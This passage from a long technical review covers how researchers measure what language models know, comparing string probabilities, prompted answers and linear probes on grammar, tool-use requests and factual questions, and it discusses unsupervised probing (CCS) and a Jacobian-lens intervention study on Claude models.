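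The 2025 analysis tested the theory on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, using GPT-2 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for English and two comparable models for Chinese. As the formula implies, the log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair rose and fell together. The difference between them also correlated with the difference in how acceptable people found the sentences. The theory predicted that this second correlation would be weaker for loosely constructed pairs, and it was in English, but there was no clear sign of this in Chinese.

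Hu and colleagues then broke up the English pairs and pooled all the sentences. They measured how well probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences by the area under a curve (AUC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means perfect separation. None of five scoring formulas exceeded 0.75, even though some corrected for sentence length and how common the words were. On intact pairs, the same models scored the grammatical sentence higher about 80% of the time.

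So we should expect even a model that has learned the grammar to show the overlap that Leivada's group found. No universal threshold on raw string probability could separate grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones anyway. A language model gives every string a probability above zero, including ungrammatical ones, and grammatical sentences can be arbitrarily long, so for any ungrammatical string there are infinitely many longer grammatical sentences that are less probable.

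This refutes the threshold argument but doesn't prove that a model that passes minimal pairs has learned rules. It might have seen similar word sequences more often in their correct form. Attractors are the best control for this, because they make the nearby words favour the wrong answer. People can also judge a sentence in isolation, and string probability alone doesn't show whether a model could do the same. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* looks for grammaticality in hidden states instead, using probes fitted to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones.

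### Do a model's answers reflect its own probabilities?

When a model answers a question about grammar correctly, it might be using the same knowledge that determines the probabilities it assigns to strings, or it might be using what it learned about grammar separately, for instance from textbooks and online discussions of usage. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tried to find out which.

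They tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters on 670 sentence pairs from BLiMP, ten from each set, and 378 pairs from articles in a linguistics journal. For each pair, they calculated the difference in log probability between the two sentences. They also asked each model eight differently worded questions that had to be answered with "1" or "2". When a question presented both sentences, they asked it in both orders and averaged the results. This cancels out any bias towards "1", which raises the score in one order as much as it lowers it in the other.

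All the models did better than chance with both methods. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when the researchers compared probabilities, and larger ones did better when asked. Nevertheless, the two methods often disagreed about individual pairs. Song and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed share of matching answers and pₑ is the share one would expect by chance. Two unrelated methods that are each right 85% of the time will still agree on about 75% of the items. If they actually agree on 81%, kappa is only about 0.25, which is roughly the value that Song's group found.

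Low agreement alone doesn't show where the answers come from, since both measurements could be noisy. The main test was therefore whether a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched another model's. The two models need to be very similar, because models with different training data will differ in many ways, and each model's answers could fit its own probabilities better for that reason alone. The closest comparison was between versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training.

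The researchers correlated each model's answers with the probabilities of every model, including its own. They used the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, because very easy pairs can't reveal a difference. No correlation exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. A model's answers fitted its own probabilities no better than those of a nearly identical model or of others in the same family. They fitted the probabilities of unrelated models slightly worse, but the general similarity between models was enough to explain that. A second experiment on word prediction, which included nonsense sentences and random sequences of words, gave the same result.

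Song and colleagues conclude that the knowledge of grammar models show when asked is real, but distinct from the knowledge they use to assign probabilities. The first claim is well supported, but the second rests on the absence of an effect that the design made hard to detect. A near-twin is the strictest control, but the more closely its probabilities resemble the model's own, the less room there is for the model's answers to match its own probabilities better than the twin's. Song's group also acknowledges that larger closed models might behave differently. The line-breaking experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 makes their conclusion more plausible, because researchers changed the width that the model reported without moving its line breaks. That experiment altered the model's internal state, which is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it tested a different skill.

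### The inarticulate gap in 101 languages

Nearly all of this evidence is about English. In October 2026, Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, extended the comparison to 101 languages using MultiBLiMP, a collection of 121,305 minimal pairs that test agreement with the subject. They call the difference between the two methods the inarticulate gap:

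gap = accuracy from string probabilities − accuracy when asked,

with both accuracies measured on the post-trained model. The question asked which of two sentences was grammatically correct in the language concerned, and they switched off written reasoning in models that had it. The largest model they tested from each of six families gave these results, averaged over all languages:

| Model | Base: probabilities | Base: asked | Post-trained: probabilities | Post-trained: asked | Gap in points |
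| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 80.9% | 54.5% | 79.2% | 57.3% | 22 |
| TinyAya (3.35B) | 76.7% | 55.0% | 74.6% | 54.8% | 20 |
| Qwen 3 (30B) | 80.4% | 71.4% | 78.1% | 68.7% | 9 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 84.2% | 73.2% | 79.5% | 74.0% | 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 (35B) | 83.5% | 81.9% | 82.4% | 80.5% | 2 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 85.6% | 84.4% | 76.1% | 82.3% | −6 |

The two models with the largest gaps are also by far the smallest in total size, so the table can't separate the effect of size from the effect of model family. Within the Gemma 3 family, the gap shrinks as the models get larger. For the seven languages with the most text on the web, including English, Russian and Spanish, it fell from 23 points in the model with 1 billion parameters to 4 points in the one with 27 billion. For the 38 languages in the next group, which includes Dutch and Turkish, it fell from 20 points to 4.

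For the 36 languages with the least text, the gap was small at every size, between 3 and 5 points for the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models. Even by string probabilities, the largest post-trained Gemma 3 model got only 62% of the pairs in these languages right, so it had little knowledge that the question could fail to reveal. A small gap can mean that a model states its knowledge well or that it has hardly any, so the gap is only informative alongside the two accuracies it is calculated from.

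The base models have gaps too. In the seven best-supported languages, the smallest Gemma 3 base model had a gap of 47 points, about twice that of its post-trained version. Across languages, the base model's gap predicted the gap after post-training fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.60). So post-training does not create the gap, and in small models it appears to reduce it, presumably by teaching them to answer questions.

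These results also qualify Lupyan's 2025 claim that base models seem unable to make explicit judgments about grammar. In his preliminary tests, models became able to separate meaning from grammar after further training on a small set of instructions, none of which was about judging sentences. The Llama 3 and TinyAya base models in the table score near chance, consistent with his claim, but the Gemma 4 base model scores 84%. Perhaps the training text of newer base models contains more questions and answers, but the developers have not released the data needed to check this.

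Gemma 4 also has a negative gap, but the table suggests that this reflects a loss during post-training rather than an ability to state more than it knew. Its accuracy measured from string probabilities fell from 86% to 76% after post-training, while its accuracy when asked fell only from 84% to 82%. Chen and Jumelet call the loss in string-probability accuracy an alignment tax and interpret it as a decline in grammatical competence. For example, the base model correctly prefers "Many details remain to be worked out", whereas the post-trained model prefers "remains".

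Part of the decline may come from the measurement. The researchers scored base models on plain text but put the sentences for post-trained models in a chat format. An assistant has little reason to produce an isolated sentence about details that remain to be worked out, so its probabilities there may be a poor guide to what it has learned. When the researchers added a short English introduction to announce a sentence in the relevant language, Gemma 4's accuracy rose from 76% to 80%, recovering less than half of the loss. Even a direct reading of probabilities therefore depends on the surrounding text and can understate what a model knows.

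Some of what Chen and Jumelet count as inarticulate knowledge may just be a preference for answering "1" or "2". Unlike Song's group, they asked about each pair in only one order, though they put the correct sentence first about as often as second. A model that habitually answers "1" therefore gains nothing by it, but it still scores about 50% even if its probabilities always shift toward the correct answer. Because MultiBLiMP tests only agreement, the gap could also be quite different for other parts of grammar.

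### When asking works better

Another October 2026 paper, Pasternak's *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, found a case in which asking a model can reveal considerably more than string probabilities do. Pasternak studied focus, the emphasis speakers give to part of a sentence. If someone asks "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is an odd one. Both answers are grammatical, and only the context makes one better.

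Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs and marked the emphasis in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics. He tested 17 post-trained models from the Gemma 4, Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5 families with three methods. He compared the probabilities of the two sentences as continuations of the context, asked the model to choose between them, and asked for a yes-or-no judgment of each sentence separately. He also ran every test without the context to check for accidental clues in the sentences. There were some clues, since larger models did slightly better than chance, but these models did far better with the context.

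String probabilities beat chance in every model. In small models, they were also more accurate than both kinds of question, consistent with the earlier studies. But the largest Gemma 4 model chose the right sentence in 95% of pairs with one wording of the question and 92% with another, well above its accuracy with string probabilities. Yes-or-no questions were generally less accurate than questions that asked the model to choose between two sentences.

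Pasternak thinks this happens because assistants rarely put a word in bold or capitals unprompted, so both sentences in a pair are unlikely as output and comparing their probabilities is less reliable. A question avoids the problem because the emphasis is already in the prompt and the model only has to produce a letter. To test this, he replaced the usual markers with random strings of symbols, which a model would be even less likely to write. Accuracy fell with both methods, but it fell more for string probabilities, even after he allowed for their higher starting point in many models. Asking the model to choose between sentences was significantly more accurate than string probabilities in 12 of 34 comparisons, up from 5 with the usual markers.

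The experiment supports his explanation, but that explanation may not account for all of Gemma 4's advantage when asked. Chen and Jumelet found that post-training had lowered the Gemma family's string-probability scores on ordinary agreement, even without unusual formatting. Comparing base and post-trained models on Pasternak's sentences would help separate the two effects.

Pasternak's results make it hard to treat string probabilities as the true measure of linguistic competence and a model's answers as a distorted one. He argues that even if Song's group is right that the two draw on different knowledge, the answers need not reflect only learned facts about grammar. A language model has to both interpret and produce text, and it may use partly different knowledge for each. A question about a sentence in the prompt would then test something like comprehension, while string probability would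 test something like production.

This is a reasonable proposal, but higher accuracy with one method doesn't establish it. A single body of knowledge could produce the same scores if each method added its own kind of error. A more decisive test would alter the representations a model uses to choose its verbs and check whether its answers about verbs also change. Neither Pasternak nor Song's group attempted this.

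## What can be read from a model's hidden states that its answers do not show?

String probabilities and answers both come from the end of a forward pass, so they reveal only information that affects the next token. A model's hidden states may contain more. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024, has a hidden state of 4,096 numbers for every token at each of its 32 layers, and researchers can record all of them as the model processes text. They usually use a linear probe to search these numbers for a particular property. Researchers who don't work for a model's developer can do this only if the model is open.

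### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model distinguishes grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. She collects labeled sentences of both kinds, runs the model on each one without needing it to write anything, and saves the hidden state of one token at every layer. The last token is a common choice because its hidden state can draw on the whole sentence.

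She then fits a logistic classifier to the saved states from one layer. For a hidden state h, the classifier calculates the probability that the sentence is grammatical as

p = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The classifier multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into the range between 0 and 1. A sum of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, a sum of 0 gives 0.5, and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. Training looks for the w and b that minimize

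−(1/N) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + α‖w‖²,

where yᵢ is 1 for a grammatical sentence and 0 for an ungrammatical one. The first part is large when the classifier is confident and wrong. The second part penalizes large weights, which makes it harder to fit the quirks of individual training sentences. The language model itself stays the same throughout.

The researcher repeats this for every layer and picks the best layer and value of α using validation data, which are labelled sentences kept out of the training set. She can't use the test data for this choice, because the highest of 32 layers' scores is usually partly due to luck and would overestimate the probe's accuracy. Finally, she tests the chosen probe on new sentences, preferably from a different source.

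A linear probe can only weigh and add numbers already in the hidden state, so its success is better evidence that the model itself represents the property. A more flexible classifier would often score higher, but it could also compute the property from other information in the hidden state.

### A probe for grammaticality

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained such a probe without any human judgments of grammar. They took 50,000 sentences from newspaper articles and old books and made a corrupted copy of each one that was long enough, by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. For example, "Have you been reading Spencer?" became "you reading Spencer Have been?" Claude Opus 4.6 judged a sample and found about 94% of the corrupted sentences ungrammatical. They trained probes on six open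 base models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and layers near the middle generally worked best.

The researchers also tested these probes on much subtler errors that linguists had constructed. On BLiMP's minimal pairs, the probe beat string probability in all six models, by between about one percentage point in OLMo 3 7B and 13 points in Gemma 2 9B, where the probe's accuracy was 88% and string probability's was 75%. The probe's advantage was clearer when the researchers pooled the sentences instead of comparing them in pairs. For Gemma 2 9B, the probe then had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.58 for string probability. Unlike string probability, a probe can learn to ignore how likely a sentence's message is.

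The probe did not win everywhere. The table shows accuracy on minimal pairs, with the range across six models for English and four for the other languages:

| Contrast | String probability | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words such as "ever" that need a negative context | 67–72% | 80–91% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 79–88% | 88–97% |
| Reflexives ("The cats licked themselves/itself") | 98–99% | 90–98% |
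| Ellipsis (words left out because the context supplies them) | 82–89% | 71–78% |
| Dutch pairs | 75–86% | 69–84% |
| Chinese pairs | 59–65% | 63–75% |

Ellipsis may be hard for this probe because its training examples included sentences with missing words, all labelled ungrammatical. The Dutch result is harder to explain. String probability works best on pairs, and it was already quite accurate in Dutch, which left less room for improvement than in Chinese. On pooled Dutch sentences, the probe did slightly better than string probability in three models and clearly better in the fourth.

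Although trained only on English, the probe also worked in other languages. In Swedish, it raised Gemma 2 9B's AUC from 0.66 to 0.83. In Russian, string probability did worse than chance in all four models (0.44 to 0.47), while the probe reached 0.58 to 0.65. Probes trained on other languages transferred poorly in the one small model tested, perhaps because English dominates that model's training text.

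Inserting random words into a sentence damages its meaning as well as its grammar, so the probe might also have learned to respond to anything odd. Wang and colleagues tested this with pairs that differ only in plausibility, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The probe was substantially worse than string probability at telling these apart, which suggests that it doesn't simply detect nonsense.

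The probe's scores correlated weakly to moderately with string probability (between 0.09 and 0.47, depending on the model and the benchmark), and adding string probability to the probe did not consistently improve its performance. But another probe recovered much of the variation in string probability from the same layers. The hidden states therefore appear to contain information about both grammar and likelihood, and a linear probe can largely separate the two. The probe distinguishes grammatical from ungrammatical sentences imperfectly, however. With an AUC of 0.79, it scores a random ungrammatical sentence above a random grammatical one about a fifth of the time.

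Wang and colleagues also asked the models directly, with a few examples in the prompt, and the probe was more accurate than the models' answers in every case. The comparison is weak evidence about what an assistant can report, because these were base models and the two smallest scored close to chance on BLiMP when asked.

### Has the model learned the task, or only the probe?

A probe with a high score may have learned the task itself. For example, any representation that identifies individual words would let a classifier memorize which of them are usually verbs, even if the model represented nothing about parts of speech. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks as a check. In a control task, every word gets a random label and keeps it wherever the word occurs. A model has no reason to represent these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorizing words. Hewitt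 and Liang defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Suppose a probe identifies parts of speech with 97% accuracy (the numbers are invented). If the same kind of probe gets 70% on the control task, its selectivity is 27 points. If it gets 92%, its selectivity is only 5 points, and memorization could account for most of its accuracy on parts of speech.

This control works for words because the same words appear in training and testing. Whole sentences rarely recur, so no probe could predict random labels for new ones, and sentence probes need other controls. The grammar probe's design includes a fairly good one, because the probe is tested on reflexives and Swedish, where having memorized what randomly shuffled English looks like would help little.

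If the training and test examples are similar, researchers can train a second classifier on the text instead of the model's hidden states. Its score shows how well the task can be solved from the examples and their wording alone.

### What a user's request requires

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, included this control in a study of assistants that use tools, such as search engines or booking systems. Before choosing a tool, an assistant has to work out what a request involves. The researchers broke this down into three yes-or-no questions:

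- Source: does the request need information beyond what it contains and what the model has learned?
- Transformation: does it need any processing, such as a calculation or a comparison?
- World effect: does it change anything, as a booking or a payment does?

"Which chemical element has the symbol Fe?" needs none of the three. A request to look up this month's utility bills and pay the largest one needs all of them. The three yes-or-no answers have eight possible combinations, so random guessing would get all three right 12.5% of the time.

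Choo and colleagues trained a separate probe for each question on 1,600 requests, 200 from each class. The probes read the hidden state of the last token in the prompt, before the model had written anything. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best layers were the 14th for source, the 7th for transformation and the 16th for world effect. The 920 test requests included 400 from subject areas that the researchers had reserved for testing and 200 based on benchmarks that they had not used for training. They also asked each model to classify the requests, with a prompt that explained the categories and gave four examples. This table shows how often each method answered all three questions correctly:

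| Model | Probe | Best text-only classifier | Model when asked | Probe, misleading requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.02% | 85.98% | 68.04% | 60.45% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.50% | 85.98% | 59.67% | 62.27% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.78% | 85.98% | 69.46% | 60.91% |
| Mistral 7B | 92.50% | 85.98% | 54.35% | 58.18% |

The probes were 25 to 38 points more accurate than the models' own answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe was right and the answer wrong on 29.6% of the requests, while the reverse happened on only 3.6%. Choo and colleagues call such information "structured but silent", meaning that the hidden states contain it but the model does not reliably express it.

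However, the probes learned from 1,600 labelled examples, while the prompts contained only four. This difference matters a lot, because even the simplest text-only classifier, which uses only the words and pairs of words in a request, got 83.26% of the requests right. That is far more than any of the models got right when asked, though the classifier does not understand requests better than Llama 3.1 8B does. Only the probes' lead of 7 to 9 points over the best text-only classifier is clearly due to the hidden states.

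Much of what the probe learns from its examples is probably where the researchers draw the line between categories. Llama's answers about world effect were almost as accurate as the probe (98% against 99%), but its answers about source were much less accurate (79% against 97%). What counts as needing outside information is partly a convention. In this scheme, buying a plane ticket needs it, but setting an alarm doesn't. A probe can pick up such conventions from 1,600 cases, while a model given four examples has to guess at many of them. Choo and colleagues acknowledge the unequal access to examples and don't claim that the models could never give the right labels. A fairer experiment would fit the probe to a few examples, put many more than four in the prompt, and measure how the gap changes.

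The misleading requests are better evidence that the hidden states represent more than the wording. In one, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, and the user asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests a live inventory, but the answer is in the request. On 220 such requests, the probes got 58.18% to 62.27% right, while the text-only classifiers got only 35.91% to 38.64%. The probes led the best text-only classifier by 20 to 24 points, much more than on ordinary requests. But the probes also scored at least 30 points lower than in the main test, so they must have been relying partly on the same superficial cues. The probes were compared only with the text-only classifiers here, so it is unknown how well the models would have done if asked.

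The experiment also does not establish that the models use this information when they choose a tool. A hidden state can contain information that plays no part in a given behaviour, like the line width in Claude Sonnet 4.5's J-space. To test whether the models use it, someone would have to alter what the probes read and see whether the model picks a different tool.

### Facts that a model does not state

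With factual questions, the right answer doesn't depend on a researcher's categories. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct, using four models from the Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B families and ten datasets. The probes' performance depended heavily on which token they read. If a model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the most informative token is at the end of "Hartford". For trivia questions and the post-trained Mistral model, moving the probe from the last token to the answer raised its AUC from 0.71 to 0.85. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave an AUC of 0.74 at best.

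This doesn't yet show that the model knows the correct answer. A student can sense that she is guessing without knowing the right answer, and a probe might detect something similar in a model. The probes also generalized poorly. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, it usually beat chance but rarely beat a simple confidence measure calculated from the model's token scores. When it did beat that measure, the two tasks mainly needed similar skills, as with two sets of factual questions. They concluded that models have several representations of correctness for different skills, rather than one general signal for truth.

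In an experiment that came closer to testing knowledge, a model answered the same question 30 times and the probe chose among the answers. This improved accuracy most when the model did not give the correct answer more often than other answers. The gain was 30 to 40 percentage points in some categories, such as questions that Mistral mostly answered wrongly.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, a study with several of the same researchers, turned this idea into a definition. For each question, they took a set of correct and incorrect answers, had some method score every answer, and calculated

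K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer).

The researchers compared two kinds of scoring method. External methods use only the model's token probabilities, either the probability of writing the answer or the probability of saying "correct" when asked to judge it. Internal methods can also use hidden states, and they chose a linear probe. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a higher average K than every external one.

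One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are the scores for Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "correct" when asked | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
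| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. The probe scores the correct answer higher in all eight, even though the model would write "BMW" about three times out of four. But K only measures the order of the scores. The probe gave the top-ranked answer a probability below 0.5, so it would have rejected all six answers if it had judged each one separately.

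The full experiment used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. In all three models, the probe achieved a higher K than the best external method for all four types of question. Its average relative advantage was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B. The best external method was always to ask the model to check an answer, which worked particularly well for Llama. So the amount of knowledge that appears hidden depends on how good the best external method is. Gekhman and colleagues' definition requires the probe to beat every possible external method, but they could only try a few, and a better prompt might shrink the gap.

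Unequal training matters here too. The probe was trained on 2,000 questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, while the prompt that asked the model to check answers contained no examples. The researchers removed questions that overlapped with the test set, so the probe can't simply have learned the facts. But it may have learned how to use the model's information, and the model might have done better with the same training.

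They trained the probe only on questions that the model had answered correctly when it picked the most probable token at each step. To get a wrong answer to the same question, they sampled at a setting that makes improbable tokens more common. If they had trained the probe on whatever the model answered, most of the correct answers would have come from topics the model handles well and most of the wrong ones from topics it handles poorly. The probe could then have scored well by detecting whether the model handles the topic well, which doesn't help to choose between two answers to the same question.

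As a side effect, the correct answers used in training were also the model's most likely answers, so the probe could have learned to prefer likely answers. One result is evidence against this. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers sampled from the model were wrong, and the researchers added the correct answer by hand. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked this added answer above every incorrect one.

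However, the 9% could be partly an artefact. Every correct answer in the training set matched the name in the researchers' database, and the answers they added by hand came from the same database, so the probe may have learned to favour names written in the database's style. Adding the names of wrong companies and people from the database would be a simple way to check this.

Using the probe to choose among the models' 1,000 answers raised accuracy modestly, from 21.2% without the probe to 23.7%. Accuracy rose to 32.0% when correct answers that the models had not written were added to the choices. Choosing a correct answer whenever the models had written one would have given 44.3%, so the probe also missed many correct answers that the models did write. All three models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the results may not carry over to today's much larger models.

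### Probing without labels

These probes all need examples with known answers, so they can't be trained on questions that nobody can answer yet. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without known answers. CCS turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one of them must be true, even if the researcher doesn't know which.

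The method records the hidden state for each statement. The most conspicuous difference between the two is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", so it subtracts the average "Yes" state from all the "Yes" states and the average "No" state from all the "No" states. It then trains a linear probe that assigns a probability of being true to each statement, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. The loss to minimize is

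L = (1/n) Σ { [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)² }.

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term favors confident outputs and is small only when one of the probabilities is close to 0. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

The prediction for "yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. Since the loss doesn't determine whether a high value means true or false, Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy. This choice uses a little information from the correct answers, though they also describe a way to avoid this.

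They tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews that the models had to classify as positive or negative. Excluding one model that had already been trained on most of the datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one option. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. They also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to induce false answers. This had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS therefore seemed able to recover the correct answer from a model's hidden states even when the model wrote a false one.

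*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) showed that the argument behind CCS fails. The method assumes that few features other than truth are consistent in this way. But a probe could set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 for every question with an odd number of letters, and do the opposite for all other questions. The two probabilities would always add up to 1 and one of them would always be 0, so the loss would be exactly zero. The same construction works for any property that divides the questions into two groups, so a low loss is no evidence that the probe has found truth.

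The proof shows that such solutions exist, but a linear probe may be unable to express them, or training may never find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and in many training runs the CCS probe instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy. In a more realistic version, they added a statement that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. The probe then predicted Alice's opinion and mostly ignored the review.

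These prompts also described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and a post-trained model needed even more emphatic wording to produce as clear a result. In a third experiment, the prompt described only Alice's general views, not her opinion about the text at hand. Almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion on the texts where it differed from the correct answer.

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that such methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the hidden states. This would also explain why a standard statistical technique that finds the direction in which the pairs differ most, without any logical constraint, works about 97% as well as CCS on the original data. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) also argues that after the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, the next most prominent feature need not be knowledge.

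Removing distracting features one by one would help with "Banana", but Alice's opinion is harder to exclude. Her beliefs follow the same logic as the truth, and representing both would help a model predict text. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same difficulty distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates. We only know that CCS often finds the right answers because its inventors could check them. On questions without known answers, an evaluator would see the same low loss whether the probe had found the truth or Alice's opinion.

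## Which tasks run without the representations a model can report?

To find out whether a model uses the information in its hidden states, researchers have to change that information and see which answers change. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) applies this approach to the representations that a model can put into words. The researchers located these representations in Claude models, replaced or removed them, and compared the effects on different tasks. The tasks that the models still performed normally are candidates for automatic competences under the independence criterion.

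### How the Jacobian lens works

The researchers looked for patterns in a hidden state that make the model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later in the text. They began by measuring how sensitive the last layer is to small changes in an earlier one. If a hidden state has d numbers, these sensitivities fill a table with d rows and d columns, called a Jacobian. An entry of 2 in row 5 and column 8 means raising the eighth number at the earlier layer by 0.01 raises the fifth number at the last layer by about 0.02.

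A table from a single text would be misleading. In a question about how many legs a spider has, strengthening the representation of "spider" would probably make "eight" more likely, because that is what the model is using the concept for. Over many different texts, the main effect should be to make "spider" itself more likely. The researchers therefore averaged the tables for each layer ℓ:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t).

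The average covers 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, every position t in them, and every position t′ from t onwards. To read a hidden state h, they multiply it by this averaged table and then apply the model's own final calculation:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h)).

Here norm rescales the numbers, W is the fixed table that turns the last hidden state into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In effect, the lens replaces all the remaining layers with one multiplication. It produces a ranked list of tokens that the hidden state generally makes the model more likely to say, whether or not the model is about to say them.

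Multiplying W by J_ℓ gives each token a list of weights, called its J-lens vector. Like the weights of a linear probe, this vector gives a score for a concept when multiplied with a hidden state, but it comes from effects on the model's output and needs no labelled examples.

An older tool, the logit lens, applies the unembedding matrix W directly to the hidden state, which assumes that all layers use the same format. It works well in late layers and poorly in earlier ones. The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer by predicting the model's final output, so it favors the final answer over intermediate steps. On a prompt with the answer "red" and the unspoken intermediate step "Mars", the tuned lens showed "red" from the early layers on, while the Jacobian lens showed "Mars" before "red".

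A model's vocabulary has more tokens than a hidden state has numbers, so with enough J-lens vectors one could build any hidden state at all. The researchers therefore allow only a few, and approximate each state as

h ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₖvₖ,

where the v's are J-lens vectors, the c's are amounts that can't be negative, and k is usually no more than 25. The J-space consists of all the states one can build in this way. For any given hidden state, this sum is its J-space component, and the rest is the remainder. After a correction for what random vectors would explain, the J-space component never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in hidden states.

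The researchers number the layers from 0 to 100 by depth. The lens's readouts are mostly noise before about layer 38, and after about layer 92 they mainly show the next token. Nearly all the experiments concern the layers in between.

To swap one concept for another, the researchers work out how much of each concept's vector a hidden state contains and exchange the two amounts:

h′ = h + (cₜ − cₛ)vₛ + (cₛ − cₜ)vₜ,

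where s is the original concept and t is its replacement. If a state contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 units of "ant", the swap takes away 2.5 units of "spider" and adds 2.5 units of "ant". The rest of the state stays the same, and the forward pass continues from there.

### Reporting a concept and reasoning with it

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" appeared in the lens readout just before the answer. When researchers swapped the "Soccer" vector for the "Rugby" one, the model named rugby instead. This is not very surprising, because they had chosen these vectors for their effect on what the model says. The result would mean little if any other representation of rugby had worked just as well.

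To test this, the researchers built representations of concepts without the J-lens. They recorded the hidden state just before the model answered "Tell me about" a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the result into its J-space component and the remainder, scaled both to the same size, and used each to swap one concept for another. The J-space component made up only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it moved the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5%, and swapping pure J-lens vectors did so in 88%.

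Even the 5% seems to have depended on the J-space. Changing the remainder can cause later layers to recompute the concept and write it into the J-space. When the researchers blocked this by holding the relevant J-space amounts at their original values, the remainder's effect fell to zero.

Reasoning is a harder test because the lens's construction doesn't guarantee that a model uses the same vectors for intermediate steps it never mentions. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, replacing the "spider" vector with the "ant" vector changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps made the answer that matched the new vector the most likely one in 70% of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

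Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model used the animal before it had worked out the number of legs. If the "ant" vector simply contained a little of the answer "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The researchers again compared the J-space with the remainder, this time using probes for the unspoken step in 90 questions. The J-space component redirected the answer in 61% of trials. The remainder did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers kept the concept from re-entering the J-space. The J-space therefore accounts for most of the effect in reasoning too, though the remainder matters more than it did for naming a concept.

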